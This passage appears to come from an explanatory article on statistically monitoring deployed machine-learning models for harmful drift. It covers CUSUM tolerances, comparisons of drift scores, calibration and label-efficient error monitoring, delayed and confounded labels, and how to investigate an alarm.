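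The size of an input shift is also a poor guide to harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies detectors for pretrained models that make predictions from tables. A simple test with points on a plane compared two changes of matched size, as measured by the model's features. Sliding the points along the boundary between two classes was harmless, while rotating the boundary made some of the model's answers wrong. The paper's detector, which uses no labels (correct answers) from deployment, mostly ignored small slides but raised alarms on larger ones. On real datasets, it also raised false alarms on a minority of harmless shifts, which the paper describes as the realistic limit for a detector without labels.

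### How large a change matters

With enough traffic, a monitor can raise an alarm that is correct but useless because the change is too small for anyone to care about. Suppose an assistant has a million requests a day and its refusal rate rises from 2% to 2.1%. Each request then supplies only about D = 0.000025 nats of evidence. For a ten-day ARL, which is 10 million requests at this volume, the formula ln(ARL)/D gives a detection delay of about 640,000 requests, or 15 hours.

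Heinrichs makes the same point about a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9%, and argues that operators should act only on relevant deviations. The operator chooses a tolerance Δ and makes it part of the null hypothesis, the claim that the monitor tries to disprove:

|μ(t) − μ₀| ≤ Δ at every time t

Here μ(t) is the model's true quality at time t and μ₀ is the baseline. The rule smooths the measurements to get an estimate μ̂(t), and raises an alarm when

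|μ̂(t) − μ₀| > Δ + c × σ̂/√(nh)

The last term allows for noise. σ̂ is the standard deviation of the measurements, adjusted for autocorrelation, and nh is the number of measurements on each side of t that go into the smoothing. The multiplier c allows for repeated checking:

c = κ × (q + ℓ²)/ℓ

In this formula, κ is a constant of the smoothing method, q sets the false alarm probability, and ℓ grows slowly as the monitoring period gets longer relative to the smoothing window.

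Suppose the chat assistant's team measures the refusal rate daily for a year, smooths over 15 days on each side, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm during the year, which makes c about 4.4. With 10,000 independent requests a day, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, so the noise term is 4.4 × 0.14/√15, or 0.16 points. If the team tolerates deviations of half a point, the alarm goes off when the smoothed rate rises above 2.66% or falls below 1.34%. Heinrichs counts improvements as deviations because an unexplained improvement is also worth investigating.

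This rule suits slow declines better than sudden faults, because the full estimate for any day requires 15 more days of data. It also needs a fixed end date, and its false alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of many measurements.

CUSUM can include a tolerance more simply. The team takes the highest acceptable refusal rate, say 2.5%, as the baseline and tunes the monitor to detect a rise from there to 4%. A refusal then adds 0.470, any other response subtracts 0.0155, and W drifts down whenever the refusal rate is below 3.2%. With b = 11.5, the ARL is at least 100,000 requests whenever the true rate is 2.5% or less. The tolerance roughly doubles the first-order delay, as an uncertain baseline does. The people responsible for the product have to decide whether the extra half a point, or 50 more refusals a day, is tolerable.

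### What different scores detect

In tests published in October 2026, Saeed and colleagues compared several scores on the same streams. Each stream began with 200 normal items, followed by 200 in which a quarter, half or all came from a shifted source. They simulated 50 streams for each source and severity. They set every threshold from 200 simulated streams without a shift so that at most 5% of such streams would trigger an alarm.

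The table shows the share of shifts detected when all the later items were shifted. In each cell, the first figure is for the model Qwen3-0.6B and the second is for the larger Qwen3-4B. The last column shows false alarms on fresh streams without a shift.

| Monitor | New subject area | Requests that fit no option | Changed mix of classes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on distance from normal embeddings | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
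| CUSUM on a learned risk score | 99%, 97% | 100%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 7%, 3% |
| CUSUM on the highest option probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 5% |
| CUSUM on entropy | 33%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 4%, 4% |
| Test on counts of predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 6%, 10% |

With the first two scores, CUSUM detected new subject areas and unfamiliar requests after an average of 2 to 13 items. But no CUSUM detector caught more than 1% of the changed class mixes, including when only half of the items were shifted. That test used news articles drawn so that some categories became up to 100 times as common as others. Each article still looked normal and the model was as confident as before, so no score computed from single items changed. The last test in the table compares the proportions of the model's 50 most recent answers with the usual ones, and it detected the change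 after about 36 items. These are small models by the standards of 2026, but CUSUM would miss the same change with a larger model if the articles looked normal to that model too.

The choice between similar scores can also matter a great deal. Entropy and the highest option probability both measure the model's uncertainty, but only the second was useful here. A likely reason is that the researchers adjusted entropy for the number of options, whereas the highest probability tends to fall as the list gets longer. Two of the three new subject areas had 20 or 77 options.

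CUSUM on the embedding distance was faster to detect the change that did much less harm. After fine-tuning, the smaller model answered 79% of normal items correctly. Its accuracy fell to 19% on banking queries, a new subject area, but only to 72% in the test where half the requests fit no option. CUSUM took 12 items on average to detect the new subject area and 7 to detect the requests that fit no option.

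The harm from the changed class mix is unclear. Saeed and colleagues say that it did not reduce accuracy, but the fine-tuned larger model got 87.4% right under the stronger imbalance, compared with 91.4% on normal data. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the normal data include three other tasks.

Some false alarm rates were above the 5% target. Chance could easily explain 6% or 7%, given how few streams were used to set and test the thresholds, but 10% is harder to explain that way. All the thresholds are also far too low for continuous use. A 5% chance of a false alarm in 400 items corresponds to an ARL of about 7,800 items, which is less than a day of the assistant's traffic.

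### Monitoring performance itself

The most direct score is whether the model was right. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, a study led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, applied CUSUM to the daily specificity of an algorithm that looks for cancer on mammograms. Specificity is the share of cancer-free exams that the algorithm correctly clears. The researchers chose it because cancer is rare in screening, so sensitivity, the share of cancers found, would be calculated from very few cases.

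Each simulated run had 100 cancer-free exams a day for 120 days. After day 60, the images went through a noise-reducing filter, which a clinic might add without telling the algorithm's developer. Average specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876. Over 1,000 runs, CUSUM detected this change after 3 to 9 days on average, depending on its settings. With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, both in standard deviations, the delay was 4.1 days and false alarms came about every 990 days. With a slack of 1 and a threshold of 4, the delay was 7.1 days and false alarms came every 14,979 days. That second interval is very uncertain because the 1,000 runs, with 60 normal days each, contain only about four such alarms in total.

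The detected change was a rise in specificity. Specificity can rise because an algorithm has become better at telling cancer-free exams from cancers, or because it flags fewer exams of every kind and so misses more cancers. A monitor that uses only cancer-free exams can't distinguish these two cases.

When a model gives probabilities, the operator can monitor its calibration, meaning whether events that it predicts with 90% probability happen 90% of the time. Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM for this in October 2025. Its increment compares the model's probability p with an adjusted probability g that would be right if calibration had failed in a particular way:

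g/(1 − g) = δ × (p/(1 − p))^γ

The increment is ln(g/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − g)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. To look for overconfidence, the operator can set δ = 1 and γ = 1/2. A prediction of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which these settings change to 3 to 1, so g is 75%. The statistic then falls by 0.18 if the event happens and rises by 0.92 if it doesn't.

This increment helps separate harmful from harmless shifts. If the predictions are calibrated, the likelihood ratio averages 1 for every value of p, so a change in the mix of easy and hard cases causes no extra false alarms. For the same reason, the monitor will miss a drop in accuracy if the model's confidence falls to match.

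Franck and colleagues tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They left birds and planes out of the training data, monitored 3,500 images without them, and then made half the images birds or planes. With limits that allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at each image, the chart raised an alarm on the 33rd image after the change. They ran four one-sided charts on this stream, each tuned to a different calibration error, and only two detected the change. New kinds of object would usually arrive more gradually, which would delay the alarm.

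Both of these monitors need the correct answer for every case. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a paper from February, need far fewer. At each step of their experiments, a person labelled one item and a second model labelled 15 others. The estimated error rate, in its simplest form, is

error rate on the 15 items according to the second model + (true error rate − error rate according to the second model) on the item labelled by a person

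Suppose the second model marks 8% of the answers wrong over many steps. On the items that people also checked, the people mark 12% wrong and the second model marks 9%. The corrected estimate is then 8 + 12 − 9 = 11%. This correction removes the second model's bias even if its labels are poor or it drifts, as a judge model can. Better labels from the second model make the estimate less noisy. If its verdicts correlate at 0.7 with the human ones, the best weighting of the two sources nearly halves the variance, which is almost as much as doubling the number of human labels would reduce it.

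The alarm goes off when a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the normal rate by more than a tolerance. The tolerance builds a minimum relevant change into the null hypothesis, as Heinrichs recommends. The guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and Zhang and colleagues generally set that limit at a generous 25%.

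In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at step 450.

Much of this delay comes from averaging over the whole history. In the test, the change came after 200 normal steps, and the average took another 80 to pass the limit. After 2,000 normal steps, the average would have taken about 800, because earlier normal steps keep it low, as they do a running sum without resets. An e-detector should avoid this added delay. After rescaling, the estimated error rate lies between 0 and 1, so new bettors could join at every step and bet that the rate exceeds the tolerated limit.

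### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

If correct answers arrive five days after the request, a monitor of correctness can't detect a problem until at least five days after it begins. The few hours CUSUM needs to detect the doubled refusal rate would add little to that delay. It makes sense to use a quick proxy for early warning and the late labels to confirm it.

Labels that arrive at different speeds cause bias as well as delay. Suppose users report wrong answers within an hour but take a week to confirm correct ones. The latest day will then always look the worst. To avoid this, the operator can group requests by the day they were made and score each day only after a fixed waiting period.

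Some labels never arrive, and the model's behaviour can determine which ones are missing. Suppose the assistant answers 9,800 requests a day, 90% of them correctly. A fault then makes it refuse another 200 hard requests a day, half of which it would have answered correctly. Accuracy among answered requests rises to 90.8%, although users get 100 fewer correct answers a day.

Medicine has a harder version of this problem, which *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) calls confounding medical interventions. In one example, an algorithm predicts whether a patient will develop septic shock under standard care. When it predicts a high risk, doctors are more likely to prescribe antibiotics early. If the treatment works, the patient avoids septic shock and the prediction looks wrong. A better algorithm that leads to better treatment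 can therefore appear less accurate.

Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but overall accuracy among these patients can change even when the algorithm has not. Most of them have low predicted risk, and the mix of patients changes as doctors learn to trust the algorithm. Feng and colleagues instead compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk, and show that this works under either of two conditions.

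- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The comparison can also take account of other recorded facts that influence doctors.
- Untreated patients may differ from the rest, but the difference stays constant. Suppose that 30% of all patients at some predicted risk would develop shock without treatment, but only 20% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat those who look worse. If the gap stays at ten points, a rise from 20% to 25% among the untreated reveals a five-point rise for everyone.

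Their CUSUM adds up the differences between actual outcomes and expected risks, estimating those risks only from earlier patients. In simulations, they varied how far doctors trusted the algorithm. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the algorithm had become worse mainly for those patients, detection took much longer because the informative cases were missing from the data. Detection also got worse when doctors began to rely on other signs just as the algorithm deteriorated, which violates the second condition. One remedy is to withhold the algorithm's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical.

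### Finding the cause before changing the model

With a ten-day ARL, most alarms are likely to be false, so the first step is to check the next few hours of traffic. At a 2% refusal rate, 2,000 new requests contain about 40 refusals, and at 4% they contain about 80. Random variation is rarely large enough to hide that difference. An ordinary significance test is valid here because the new requests were not used to trigger the alarm.

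If the change is real, CUSUM also estimates when it began, which is just after W was last at zero. The team can compare that time with its log of releases. The estimate may be off by hundreds of requests when each request carries little evidence, but at 10,000 requests a day that is only an hour or two.

To tell whether the users or the system changed, the team can then run stored prompts from before the alarm through the current system, including its tools and retrieval. If 2,000 of them again produce about 40 refusals, the extra refusals come from new requests. If they produce 80, something in the system has changed. Neither result shows whether the extra refusals are mistakes, so someone still has to read a sample of them.

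When the inputs have changed, the cause may be the population or the software that prepares the data. For example, a bank's model may suddenly receive many applications with the income field blank. More applicants may be leaving it blank, or a bug may be deleting their entries, and only the bug can be repaired. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known answers to estimate how well the model is performing now and how much a repair would help. On real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

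Some detectors partly diagnose the problem when they raise an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. When the method does raise an alarm, it distinguishes a change in the correct answers from an extreme change in the inputs.

Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating the model after an alarm, because the reason for the failure usually matters. They suggest checking whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions such as the season or time of day differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of object have appeared. Automatic retraining can also make a problem harder to notice. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large change, and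 fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm after a smaller one. A late or missing alarm is welcome if the retrained model has recovered, but it also means that nobody investigates what went wrong in the meantime.

While people investigate an alarm, the system can become more cautious. After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues had their models answer only when a stricter confidence rule allowed it. On general-knowledge questions, this cut the share of streams with more than 10% wrong answers from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, and only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. But when requests fitted none of the options, the stricter rule raised that share from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

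They also tested each retrained model before deploying it. A new version had to beat the old one on 80 held-out items at the 10% significance level and lose no more than five points of accuracy on earlier tasks. This check rejected every update made when nothing had changed. But it also rejected three updates to the larger model that had improved accuracy on those items by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 items are too few to confirm such gains. For example, if an update corrects 10% of the answers and spoils 5%, it corrects eight of the 80 and spoils four, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 19% of the time. With 200 items, it corrects 20 and spoils 10, and the probability falls to 5%.
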